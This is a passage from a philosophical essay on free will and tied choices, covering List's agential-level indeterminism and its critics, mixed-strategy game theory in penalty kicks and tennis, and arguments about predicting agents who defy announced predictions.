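One objection is that the right tin seems possible only to people who don't know that the walker is in s1. List can reply that whether the right tin is open to her doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Someone who knew she was in s1 could still see that her wants, her beliefs and the two tins don't determine which one she takes.

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, models the objection with probabilities. In his example, the world starts in one of three physical states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third give rise to the same agential state but lead to different agential states later. Given that shared state, the two later states have probabilities of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Both are above zero, so the agent seems to have two possible futures.

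But the world can be in only one physical state at a time. If we give the actual state a probability of 1, one of the two later agential states also gets a probability of 1, and the other gets 0. Gebharter argues that spreading the probability over several physical states makes sense only as a measure of what the agent doesn't know. The model can then explain why she feels free, but it doesn't show that she is free, as List wanted it to.

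*On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will* (Galeazzi and Rendsvig, 2022) quotes List's answer to objections of this kind. Indeterminism at a higher level means that the higher-level state doesn't settle what happens next at that level. This definition doesn't mention the underlying physical state, so higher-level indeterminism is compatible with s1 settling everything. Gebharter adds a physical fact to the agential description by giving s1 a probability of 1.

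Gebharter could reply that the walker's physical state is still a fact about her, and ask why we should ignore it. But anyone who talks about what is possible has to leave out some facts. If we also gave a probability of 1 to whatever she does next, only one action would be possible even in an indeterministic world. So Gebharter needs a reason to hold the present physical state fixed but not the future. The natural reason is that the past and present are already settled, and List's critics have a stronger argument when they start from that premise.

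### Could she have made it happen?

Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's model is consistent, but they deny that it shows anyone can do otherwise. They consider two accounts of what an agential state is. If it is a set of physical states that the agent can't tell apart, her freedom is an illusion that comes from not knowing which one she is in. If it is instead the range of things she can bring about, the walker in s1 must be able to bring about her taking the right tin. To do that, she would have to make s1 lead to a different future, give it a different past, or jump from s1 into s2, none of which is believable.

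List doesn't need any of these absurd powers. He can say that if she had taken the right tin, she would already have been in s2, not that she could have started in s1 and switched. But her ability then depends on a physical state that she wasn't in and couldn't have put herself in.

Galeazzi and Rendsvig also propose a stricter test for openness, which requires two different actual agential histories. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because they assume that the world is in exactly one state at each time. There is then only one actual history, so even an indeterministic world would fail. A better test would be whether the actual physical past and the laws allow more than one agential history. A deterministic world would still fail, but an indeterministic one could pass.

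They think nobody can yet say whether determinism and free will are compatible, because nobody knows how to translate between physics and psychology. They compare the problem to judging whether a Danish sentence contradicts an Italian one without a dictionary. This seems too cautious. We don't need a complete dictionary to see that if s1 always leads to the left tin, a person in s1 won't take the right one.

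### Holding the past fixed

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of what he called the consequence argument. He argued that nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together imply everything people do. In that case, nobody has any choice about what they do.

Cyr and Gilley explain that those who think people could still do otherwise usually say either that the past would have been different if a person had acted differently, or that the laws would have been. Both responses are hard to accept, because most people think that what we can do now depends on what has already happened and on how nature works. They argue that List faces the same difficulty, although he seems to avoid it. Given the actual physical past and the laws, the walker is in s1 and takes the left tin. She can take the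 right one only if we let the past or the laws vary.

In List's model, the possible histories differ in their physical past. If physics is deterministic, two histories can't be physically identical up to some moment and then diverge. So the history that contains s2 must have differed from the actual one in some physical detail from the very beginning.

List replies that the consequence argument makes a category mistake, because "having a choice" belongs to the level of agency and the argument applies it to facts of physics. Cyr and Gilley answer that people can have a choice about facts of physics. For example, someone who presses a button that puts an electron into a particle collider has a choice about whether the electron is there. Cyr and Gilley are right, so List needs a better reply to the consequence argument.

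List has a reason to let part of the past vary. He holds fixed everything that psychology can describe about the walker's past and lets only the underlying physical details change. If the best theories of behaviour should settle what is possible for her, that is a reason to hold the psychological facts fixed but not the physical details. Cyr and Gilley say that a new reason to let the past vary would advance the debate, but they think List hasn't offered one, and they find it unclear how an appeal to the level of agency could provide it.

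Cyr and Gilley compare List's model to a video game. A player thinks that she can bring about either of two results from her current position. But different strings of code can produce the same position on her screen, and the string that is running will lead to only one of the results. Cyr and Gilley think that if she learned this, she should conclude that she never had a genuine alternative. That seems right if she is asking about this run of the game. She could still truthfully tell another player that either result is possible from that position, which is closer to what List's definition captures.

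### Has List changed the question?

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, thinks List has shown something true but hasn't addressed the traditional problem. People worry about determinism because they want to know whether anyone deserves blame. Theories of behaviour try to explain what people do, and a theory can explain a practice without justifying it. For example, an anthropologist can explain an ancient religion by describing what its followers believed, without showing that their gods existed. So even if the best theories of behaviour assume that people have options, those options may not be the kind that make blame fair.

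List told Wright in correspondence that responsibility also belongs to the level of agency, so we should look there for whatever it requires. Wright agrees that it belongs there, but replies that people's ordinary idea of responsibility might still require physics to be indeterministic, and nothing in List's argument rules that out. This gap is serious when deciding whether to blame someone, but it matters less here because the walker's choice of the left tin raises no question of blame.

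Wright's second objection concerns what people ordinarily mean by "could". Suppose you live in London and think on Friday that you could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but you stay at home. Wright argues that if the laws of physics were always going to keep the atoms of your body in London, your body couldn't have been in Manchester, and so neither could you.

He supports this with a simpler case, in which a machine fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light if it misses. The machine is deterministic, but no one can tell from its visible settings which light will come on. Suppose that a detector measures each atom after it leaves the machine, and that scientists have learned from many trials which readings come before a red light. Once they see such a reading, it would be strange to say that the green light could still come on.

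List can agree with this. A reading on a display is part of the visible surroundings, so the higher-level state has changed, and the new state allows only a red light. The case is harder for List without a detector. Wright thinks that when we look back at an atom that went through the slit, we should say it could never have turned on the green light. Kratzer's account suggests that both sides can be right, because the green light couldn't have come on in view of that atom's path but could have in view of how the scientists set up the machine.

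### Kenny's dart player

Kenny defended a similar position before List, who acknowledges him as a forerunner. In his lecture, Kenny distinguishes psychological determinism, in which laws about things like wants and beliefs settle what people do, from physiological determinism, in which laws about the nervous system do. He thinks that acting because one wants to is compatible with physiological determinism but not with psychological determinism.

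Kenny considers the objection that a person's actions are mostly physical movements, so if the movements are determined, the actions must be too. He replies with an example from darts. He can usually hit the dartboard, and on a particular throw he may do so by hitting the centre. Hitting the board and hitting the centre are then the same event, but he has the ability to hit the board and lacks the ability to hit the centre. So even when two descriptions fit the same event, a person may have the ability to do what one describes without having the ability to do what the other describes.

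The example shows that the objection, as Kenny states it, is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. It also doesn't answer critics who don't claim that actions are identical with movements but still argue that the physical state fixes what a person does. Kenny also considers Davidson's idea that events are determined only under certain descriptions, but he doesn't find it conclusive because some impossibilities, such as his being unable to fly, don't depend on description.

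The dart player is also a problem for List. Some physical states in which Kenny aims at the board lead to the dart landing in the centre, so hitting the centre is agentially possible for him, although he doesn't have the ability to do it. List mentions that the philosopher David Storrs-Fox suggested to him a further requirement, that the person would succeed if she tried. Kenny would usually miss the centre if he tried to hit it, but the walker would take whichever tin she tried to take.

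Kenny gives another example that resembles the friend's position. He knows identical twins, whom he calls Tweedledum and Tweedledee. When he meets one of them, he can always tell that it is one or the other, but never which. The walker can take whichever tin someone asks her for, so the tie limits only her friend's ability to predict.

### How much openness does a habit leave?

List agrees with Kenny that psychological determinism would be a threat. If a complete psychological description of the walker allowed only one action, then by List's definition she couldn't do otherwise. This matters for ties because tie-breakers such as habits and where someone is looking are also part of psychology.

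Suppose eight equally likely physical states fit the description "she wants soup and sees two equal tins", and four lead her to take one tin and four the other. We can then add tie-breakers to the description one at a time.

| Description of the walker | States that lead to the left tin | States that lead to the right tin | What is open to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants soup and sees two equal tins | 4 | 4 | Either tin |
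| She is also using her right hand | 1 | 3 | Either tin |
| She is also looking at the right tin | 0 | 2 | The right tin only |

Knowing which hand she is using raises the probability that she takes the tin on the right from 1/2 to 3/4, but both tins remain open. Also knowing where she is looking leaves only one open. Adding detail to a description can't make possible an action that the description ruled out, so the number of open actions can only stay the same or fall. Her earlier purchases are also relevant detail, because List compares histories, not just present states.

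For List, the description should include what the best theory of agency includes, so we can't make it as thin as we like. If we left out the walker's broken arm, for example, lifting a heavy box would count as possible for her. List suggests that the best theory will be some advanced form of psychological decision theory, and such a theory would surely include habits that help to predict what people do.

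He doubts that psychology will turn out to be deterministic. Researchers can usually attribute only part of the variation in people's behaviour to things like genes and upbringing, which only change the probabilities. The shelf experiments fit this pattern, since even a good tie-breaker left many choices unexplained. But these figures describe groups, and even if 62% of shoppers take the right-most object, each shopper might still be following a strict rule of her own that nobody has discovered. So the evidence doesn't yet show that a complete psychology would leave the choice of tin open.

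List's definition also gives an odd result for strict habits. Suppose the walker always takes the right-hand tin when she has no preference. If the habit is part of her agential state and has no exceptions, only the right tin is open to her, just as only one action is open to the person with the obsession. Yet offering her a coin would be enough to make her take the left tin, while it might do nothing for someone with an obsession. The definition doesn't distinguish the two cases because it covers only what can happen in her actual situation, where nobody is offering her a coin.

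The friend's original claim still holds. If we describe only the walker's beliefs and goals, both tins are open to her, even if a fuller description would rule one out. List (2023) says it makes no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level of description. Similarly, we can't say whether the right tin is open to her until we decide which facts about her to include.

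### Ties and free will

List argues that when several actions are possible for a person, the one she takes need not be a fluke. His example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said "here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. List thinks that Luther could have withdrawn it, but that his refusal wasn't a fluke because it was the only action he could fully endorse.

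This answer doesn't work for a tie, because the walker would endorse taking either tin. As far as her reasons go, her choice may well be a fluke. But she could have done otherwise and endorsed it just as much, a possibility that List says people generally lack. Luther, for example, could have done otherwise only by betraying his convictions.

Van Inwagen thinks that ties like that of Buridan's ass are among the few kinds of case in which people can have free will. He holds that free will requires indeterminism, and in *When Is the Will Free?* (1989) he argued that even in an indeterministic world, people can rarely do otherwise. He thinks that someone who sees one option as clearly right, and has no inclination to do anything else, can't do anything else. Besides ties, the exceptions include conflicts between duty and inclination and choices between values that can't be compared.

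Mark Balaguer, another philosopher who connects free will with indeterminism, focuses on "torn decisions". In a torn decision, a person has reasons for two or more options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without settling the question. The options needn't be equally good, because one may be better without her realizing it. Balaguer thinks such a decision can be free if nothing determines beforehand which option she takes, and that only science can discover whether any torn decisions are undetermined in this way.

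Balaguer and List would therefore draw different conclusions if neuroscientists found that the state of a person's brain always settles her torn decisions in advance. Those decisions wouldn't be free in Balaguer's sense, but they could still be free in List's sense, unless psychologists could also describe what settled them in terms of her habits, moods or other mental states.

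## Opponents and announced predictions

The walker loses nothing when her friend predicts her route correctly, and so far he hasn't told her his predictions. In other cases, a correct prediction can harm the agent, or she might hear the prediction before she acts. Either way, the predictor can affect the behaviour he is trying to predict.

### A penalty kick

A footballer taking a penalty does worse if the goalkeeper correctly guesses which way she will shoot. He has to dive before he can see where the ball is going. Suppose she can shoot left or right, and "left" means the same side of the goal for both players. Her chances of scoring are as follows.

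| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| She shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| She shoots right | 90% | 70% |

If the keeper foresaw every kick, she would do best to shoot right every time and score 70%. She can do better by being harder to predict. Let p be the probability that she shoots left. Her chance of scoring is then

0.5p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.4p if he dives left, and

0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p if he dives right.

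A keeper who knows p, but can't foresee individual kicks, will dive whichever way gives her the lower chance.

| How often she shoots left | She scores if he dives left | She scores if he dives right | What a keeper who knows this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 74% | 74% |
| 1 in 3 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Always | 50% | 90% | 50% |

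Her best plan is to shoot left one time in three. By the same arithmetic, the keeper should dive left one time in three. Each plan is a mixed strategy, which means it gives each action a fixed probability. Together they form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only their own plan.

When the keeper follows his plan, she scores 76.7% of the time whichever way she shoots, so the two kicks are tied for her. She could shoot right today without lowering her chance of scoring. But if she always shot right and the keeper noticed, he would always dive right and she would score only 70% of the time. The one-in-three frequency therefore comes from the keeper's ability to exploit other frequencies, not from her own preferences.

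Suppose a sponsor now pays her for shooting left, and the money is worth as much to her as six percentage points of scoring chance. If the keeper doesn't know, she will shoot left every time. If he does know, he will dive left 43% of the time instead of 33%, which makes a left kick worth 72.7 + 6 = 78.7 points to her, the same as a right kick. She still shoots left one time in three, because at any other frequency one dive would be better for him than the other. Unlike the coin that settled the walker's route, the payment changes how often the keeper dives left but not how often the kicker shoots left.

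The walker's indifference was consistent with any probabilities for her routes, but an opponent can make the probabilities definite. Even then, a forecast of one in three leaves the keeper with about 0.92 bits of uncertainty, not much less than the 1 bit for a coin toss. The kicker must also avoid patterns, and the guessing machines showed that people do this badly.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

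The kicker's two options are tied only if she expects the keeper to dive left one time in three, and it isn't obvious why she should expect that. Bicchieri (2009), in *Rationality and Indeterminacy*, points out that each player in a game both chooses and predicts the other's choice. Game theorists often assume that the players are rational, that each knows the other is, that each knows the other knows this, and so on, but even these assumptions aren't enough to produce the equilibrium. The kicker might shoot left because she expects the keeper to dive right. She might expect that because she thinks he expects her to shoot right, and so on without end. A similar chain supports each of the other actions, so someone who knew only the rules, the odds and the players' rationality couldn't rule out any action.

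Experience may predict an opponent better than reasoning does. Bicchieri describes the economist Ken Binmore's distinction between an equilibrium that players deduce and one they have come to expect from what usually happens. For example, a goalkeeper who has watched hundreds of penalties doesn't need to deduce how often people shoot left.

Some ties in games are easier to remove. In one of Bicchieri's examples, a seller asks either $1 or $2 for something worth $3 to the buyer. If the buyer is certain the price will be $1, planning to accept either price is tied with planning to accept only $1, because the higher price will never come up. But if there is a tiny chance that the seller will ask $2 by mistake, accepting either price is better, since paying $2 for something worth $3 beats getting nothing. A seller who understands this will ask $2. A small chance of a mistake won't remove the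 tie in the penalty this way, because the penalty has no equilibrium in which either player's action is certain.

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, the economists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) offer an interpretation in which the kicker's mixed strategy can describe what the keeper believes about her, so nobody has to act at random. She may have already decided to shoot right, and "one in three" is then the probability the keeper gives to a left kick.

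They show that in a game with two players, these beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs, beliefs and rationality. Suppose the keeper thinks the kicker is equally likely to shoot left or right. Diving left is then better for him. If she knows what he believes, she will be sure he is going to dive left, so she will shoot right. But if he knows she is sure of that, he can't think that both kicks are equally likely. The same kind of contradiction follows from any belief other than a one-in-three chance that she shoots left.

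This explains how a mixed strategy can be a good forecast of someone who isn't randomising. It doesn't explain why players would know each other's beliefs so well, or why a kicker would shoot left a third of the time over a season. But if she shot left at some other rate, a keeper who studied her record would soon stop believing that the chance was one third.

### Harsanyi's small differences

In *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973), John Harsanyi removes the tie by assuming that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways the other player can't see. For example, the kicker might have a sore toe today or dislike the turf on one side of the spot.

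Suppose the kicker's preference for shooting left is worth between −1 and 1 percentage points of scoring chance to her, with every value equally likely, and the keeper has a similar preference between his dives. In equilibrium, she shoots left when that value is above 0.34, which happens 32.8% of the time, and he dives left 33.9% of the time. If both preferences are ten times weaker, both frequencies are within 0.1 percentage points of 33.3%. Harsanyi proved that nearly every mixed-strategy equilibrium can arise this way, a result economists call purification.

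On this account, the kicker almost always slightly prefers one side, so she is choosing in the narrow sense. A friend who knew her reasons could predict every kick, but her kicks look random to the keeper, who doesn't know about her toe. The explanation resembles a random-utility model, except that the size of her hidden preferences hardly affects how often she shoots left.

Purification also requires very accurate beliefs. If the keeper dived left 33.9% of the time but the kicker thought it was 35%, shooting right would look at least a point better to her, and no leaning would be strong enough to make her shoot left. Real players are unlikely to judge each other that finely, so purification seems more convincing as a proof that unpredictable play doesn't require ties than as a description of how kickers decide.

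### Tennis serves and real penalties

Economists have tested the theory on professional athletes, who have plenty of practice and strong incentives to win. If a tennis player wins more points by serving left than by serving right, she should serve left more often until her opponent adjusts. In equilibrium, both serves should win equally often. Each choice should also not depend on her previous ones, or her opponent could exploit the pattern.

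In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders studied ten matches between top male players. They divided the serves by server and by the side of the court he served from, which gave 40 sets of data. At the 5% significance level, they could reject equal winning rates for serves to the left and right in only one of the 40, while chance alone would produce two on average. But the players switched direction too often, so a receiver who knew a player's last serve could have predicted the next one slightly better than if he knew only how often the player served in each direction.

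A test like this can easily miss a real difference, because luck alone can produce a large one. If a player serves 40 times to each side and has a 65% chance of winning each point, the win rates on the two sides will differ by more than ten percentage points about three times in ten.

In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002), Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose examined 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that kickers were equally likely to score in every direction they used. Few players took many penalties, so most of the evidence came from combining data on players who may have had different abilities.

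Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, studied a larger sample of 1,417 penalties. He sorted them by whether the ball went to the side that suited the kicker's stronger foot (the natural side) or to the other side. Kickers scored 69.9% of the time when both players went to the natural side and 58.3% when both went to the other side. When the players went to different sides, kickers scored 92.9% of the time shooting to the natural side and 95.0% shooting to the other. Predictions calculated from these rates with the method above were very close to what the players did.

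| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kickers shoot to the other side | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Keepers dive to the other side | 42.0% | 42.3% |

He also found that players' choices didn't depend on their previous ones, unlike those of the tennis players.

Later studies with far more data gave mixed results. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million tennis serves from over 3,000 matches. Winning rates fitted the theory very closely for men and somewhat less well for women, and better-ranked players followed it more closely. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found clear departures from the theory. Baseball pitchers threw too many fastballs, American football teams passed too rarely, and both switched choices too often from one play to the next.

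The theory predicts well how often some experts choose each option, but skill and high stakes don't guarantee accurate predictions. The results also can't show whether a given player was picking between tied options or had a private reason for each choice, because both would produce the same frequencies.

### Scriven's defiant agent

If the kicker learned which way the keeper had decided to dive, she would shoot the other way and score 90% of the time. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar idea to argue that nobody can predict certain agents, even in secret.

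His agent cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she takes. He calls such a person a "contrapredictive". Suppose the walker has become one, and that she knows everything her friend knows about her and has time to work out what follows from it. She still has three shortest routes: a, b and c. Scriven's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose the friend's information implies that she will take a, and that she really will.
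2. She has the same information, so she can work out that he is predicting a.
3. She would rather prove him wrong, so she takes b or c.
4. So she doesn't take a, which contradicts the first step.

Scriven concludes that the friend's information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. The friend doesn't have to announce his prediction, because the agent can work it out for herself.

When the options differ in value, defying a prediction can mean choosing a worse one. Scriven's condition is that the agent must value surprising the predictor more than the difference between the best and worst options. When all the options are tied, that difference is zero, so the slightest pleasure in proving her friend wrong is enough. If there were only one bridge and a long way round, she would have to enjoy his embarrassment enough to walk the extra distance.

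She could also try to surprise him by picking at random. With n equally likely options, she would succeed with probability (n − 1)/n. If she instead works out his prediction and avoids it, she succeeds every time, which raises her expected payoff by 1/n of the value of surprising him. That gain is half the value with two bridges, but only a seventieth with 70 routes.

Reversing his first prediction doesn't help the friend, because she is trying to falsify his final prediction, however many times he reverses it. A third person might predict that she won't take a, but with 70 equally likely routes, this only reduces his uncertainty from 6.13 bits to 6.11. The third person can also be sure only if she isn't trying to defy him too. If she is, she can defy both predictors by taking a third route. In general, with n options, she can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong.

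Predicting percentages doesn't help either. If the friend concludes that she will go by the river on 40% of mornings, she can go that way on 60%. Scriven's method of swapping the two percentages fails when the forecast is exactly 50%, but she can defy that forecast by going by the river on any other percentage of mornings.

### How much calculation each side needs

Lewis and Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They argued that he had overlooked how much each side needs to calculate. To predict the walker, her friend has to work out the result of all her calculations, including her attempt to copy his. To copy his prediction, she has to work through all his calculations, including his attempt to predict hers. Scriven assumed that both could finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this.

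Suppose she can do a million steps of calculation before she has to leave. A friend who can do sufficiently more may be able to follow her reasoning to the end and predict her route, while she runs out of time before she can work out his prediction. With more time, she may be able to beat him, but a still more powerful predictor might beat her. So every predictor could meet a walker he can't predict, although every walker could also meet a predictor who can predict her. Scriven needed the stronger conclusion that some possible walker could defeat every possible predictor.

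Lewis and Richardson argue that if the walker can have unlimited time, so that she can always outlast her friend, he should be able to have it too, and then neither might ever finish. This seems a good objection to the claim that she can defeat secret predictions. But if the friend tells her his prediction, she doesn't have to calculate it, and she can defy even a much faster thinker.

### Porridge or prunes?

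In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay considers what happens when an agent is told a prediction of her own choice. He imagines a person choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and an observer who knows every detail of her brain and can calculate what it will do. If the observer shows her his prediction, her brain changes, but his prediction was based on its earlier state. If he allows for the effect of reading it, the prediction may change, and so may its effect. MacKay thinks this leads to an endless regress, so the observer can never offer her a prediction "without fear of contradiction".

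He uses this to distinguish voluntary actions from involuntary ones. A doctor can tell a patient that she is about to sneeze, and hearing this won't help her stop. But if someone tells her that she will choose porridge, she can reconsider.

But the regress isn't always endless. The observer could instead work out what she would do after hearing each possible prediction, then look for one that would come true.

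| If he says "porridge", she takes | If he says "prunes", she takes | Predictions he can correctly announce |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

Only the defiant person in the last row makes a correct announcement impossible. Someone who loves porridge and doesn't mind being predictable belongs in the first row. MacKay might reply that this person could still have defied the observer if she had wanted to. That ability may matter for her freedom, but it doesn't make the announcement wrong.

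People with tied options are especially likely to be in the last two rows, because they lose nothing by either following a prediction or defying it. If the walker's friend tells her, "You'll go past the bakery," the remark may be enough to break the tie. She might go that way to be agreeable, or take another street to tease him. To predict the effect of his announcement, he needs to know how she feels about being predicted.

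Scriven discusses a similar result for groups by the economist Herbert Simon. Suppose a forecaster announces what percentage of commuters will use the north bridge, and people avoid a bridge they expect to be crowded. If a forecast of x% leads (80 − 0.6x)% to use the north bridge, a forecast of 50% will be right. Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists if the response changes smoothly. Scriven objects that the response may jump. If 60% use the north bridge after a forecast of 50% or less, but only 40% do after any higher forecast, no announced figure can be right. Ties make such jumps more likely, since many otherwise indifferent commuters may all switch as soon as they hear that one bridge will be busier.

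MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, extends his argument to conversation. When two people are each forming a picture of what the other thinks, a complete description of either has to include details that depend on the other. He concludes that, even if physics is deterministic, neither can be given a full account of their shared future that would be true whatever they both thought of it.

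### A prediction that is part of the world

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, remove the race between calculations by requiring the predictor to reveal his answer at a fixed time before the agent acts. The agent then does the opposite. If P is the prediction, either 0 or 1, and A is the action, she always makes A = not-P. For the prediction to be right, P must equal A, so the predictor has to solve

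P = not-P

which has no solution, however fast he thinks or however much he knows.

The action can still be completely determined. Suppose the predictor writes down 0 whenever he can't find a solution. The agent will then do 1. Everyone, including the predictor, can see this in advance, but he can't use it to write a correct prediction, because if he wrote 1, the agent would do 0.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difficulty by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the starting conditions and the laws fix both P, the prediction made inside the universe, and A, the outcome. An observer outside the universe can set his own prediction, P*, equal to A because P* has no effect on anything inside. A predictor inside can make only P, which is already fixed, and nothing guarantees that it equals A. The two often match in practice because the prediction barely affects the outcome, as when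 an astronomer predicts Jupiter's position.

They think Scriven was wrong to say that the available information can't imply what the defiant agent will do. If the information is complete and physics is deterministic, it does imply what she will do, but the predictor can't tell her the conclusion without making it false. That seems right, and it explains why a limit on prediction is no evidence against determinism. Scriven himself thought determinism survived his argument, because we could still explain the agent's action afterwards.

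A very simple machine can defy predictions that are announced to it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when someone enters the prediction "green" and green when someone enters "red". The box follows deterministic rules, so a system can defy predictions without having a mind or violating the laws of physics.

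Ismael argues that no one inside the universe could know enough about the past to predict with certainty what such a box will do. To be certain what the box will do a second from now, a predictor would have to know about everything that could reach it within that second, such as a burst of radiation. Since nothing travels faster than light, some of that information can't have reached the predictor yet.

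This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have perfect foresight, but it doesn't seem to be why the predictor fails with this box. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar point about small errors of measurement. A device can be built so that slight disturbances don't change which light comes on, so a predictor could know enough about it and still fail. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, also deny that the puzzle requires us to rule out a perfect predictor. Their everyday example is someone who predicts that you will eat eggs tomorrow morning, and claims both that the prediction is right and that hearing it will make you decide against eggs. These claims contradict each other, whatever the speaker knows about physics.

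Dorst agrees that there is no true paradox, but thinks we should prefer a deeper explanation of why the predictor can't succeed if we can find one. The equation is enough to explain why the walker's friend can't succeed. He can't be right if he tells her a prediction that she will make false.

### Keeping the prediction secret

Suppose the friend writes down "north bridge", seals it in an envelope and opens it after the walker has crossed. If physics is deterministic and he somehow knew enough about her and her surroundings, he could be right every time, provided she couldn't find out or work out what he had written. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that a predictor may have the correct answer in memory but be unable to reveal it without making it wrong.

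The envelope doesn't help a friend who knows only her reasons, since they still favour neither bridge.

An announcement might help him. If he knows that she enjoys proving him wrong, he can say "You'll take the north bridge" and write "south" in the envelope. As long as she believes the announcement is his real prediction, her wish to defy him breaks the tie, and he can predict her choice from her reasons alone. The trick fails if she suspects it, because she will then try to defy whatever is in the envelope. It also works much less well with 70 routes, because if he names one, she still has 69 ways to prove him wrong.
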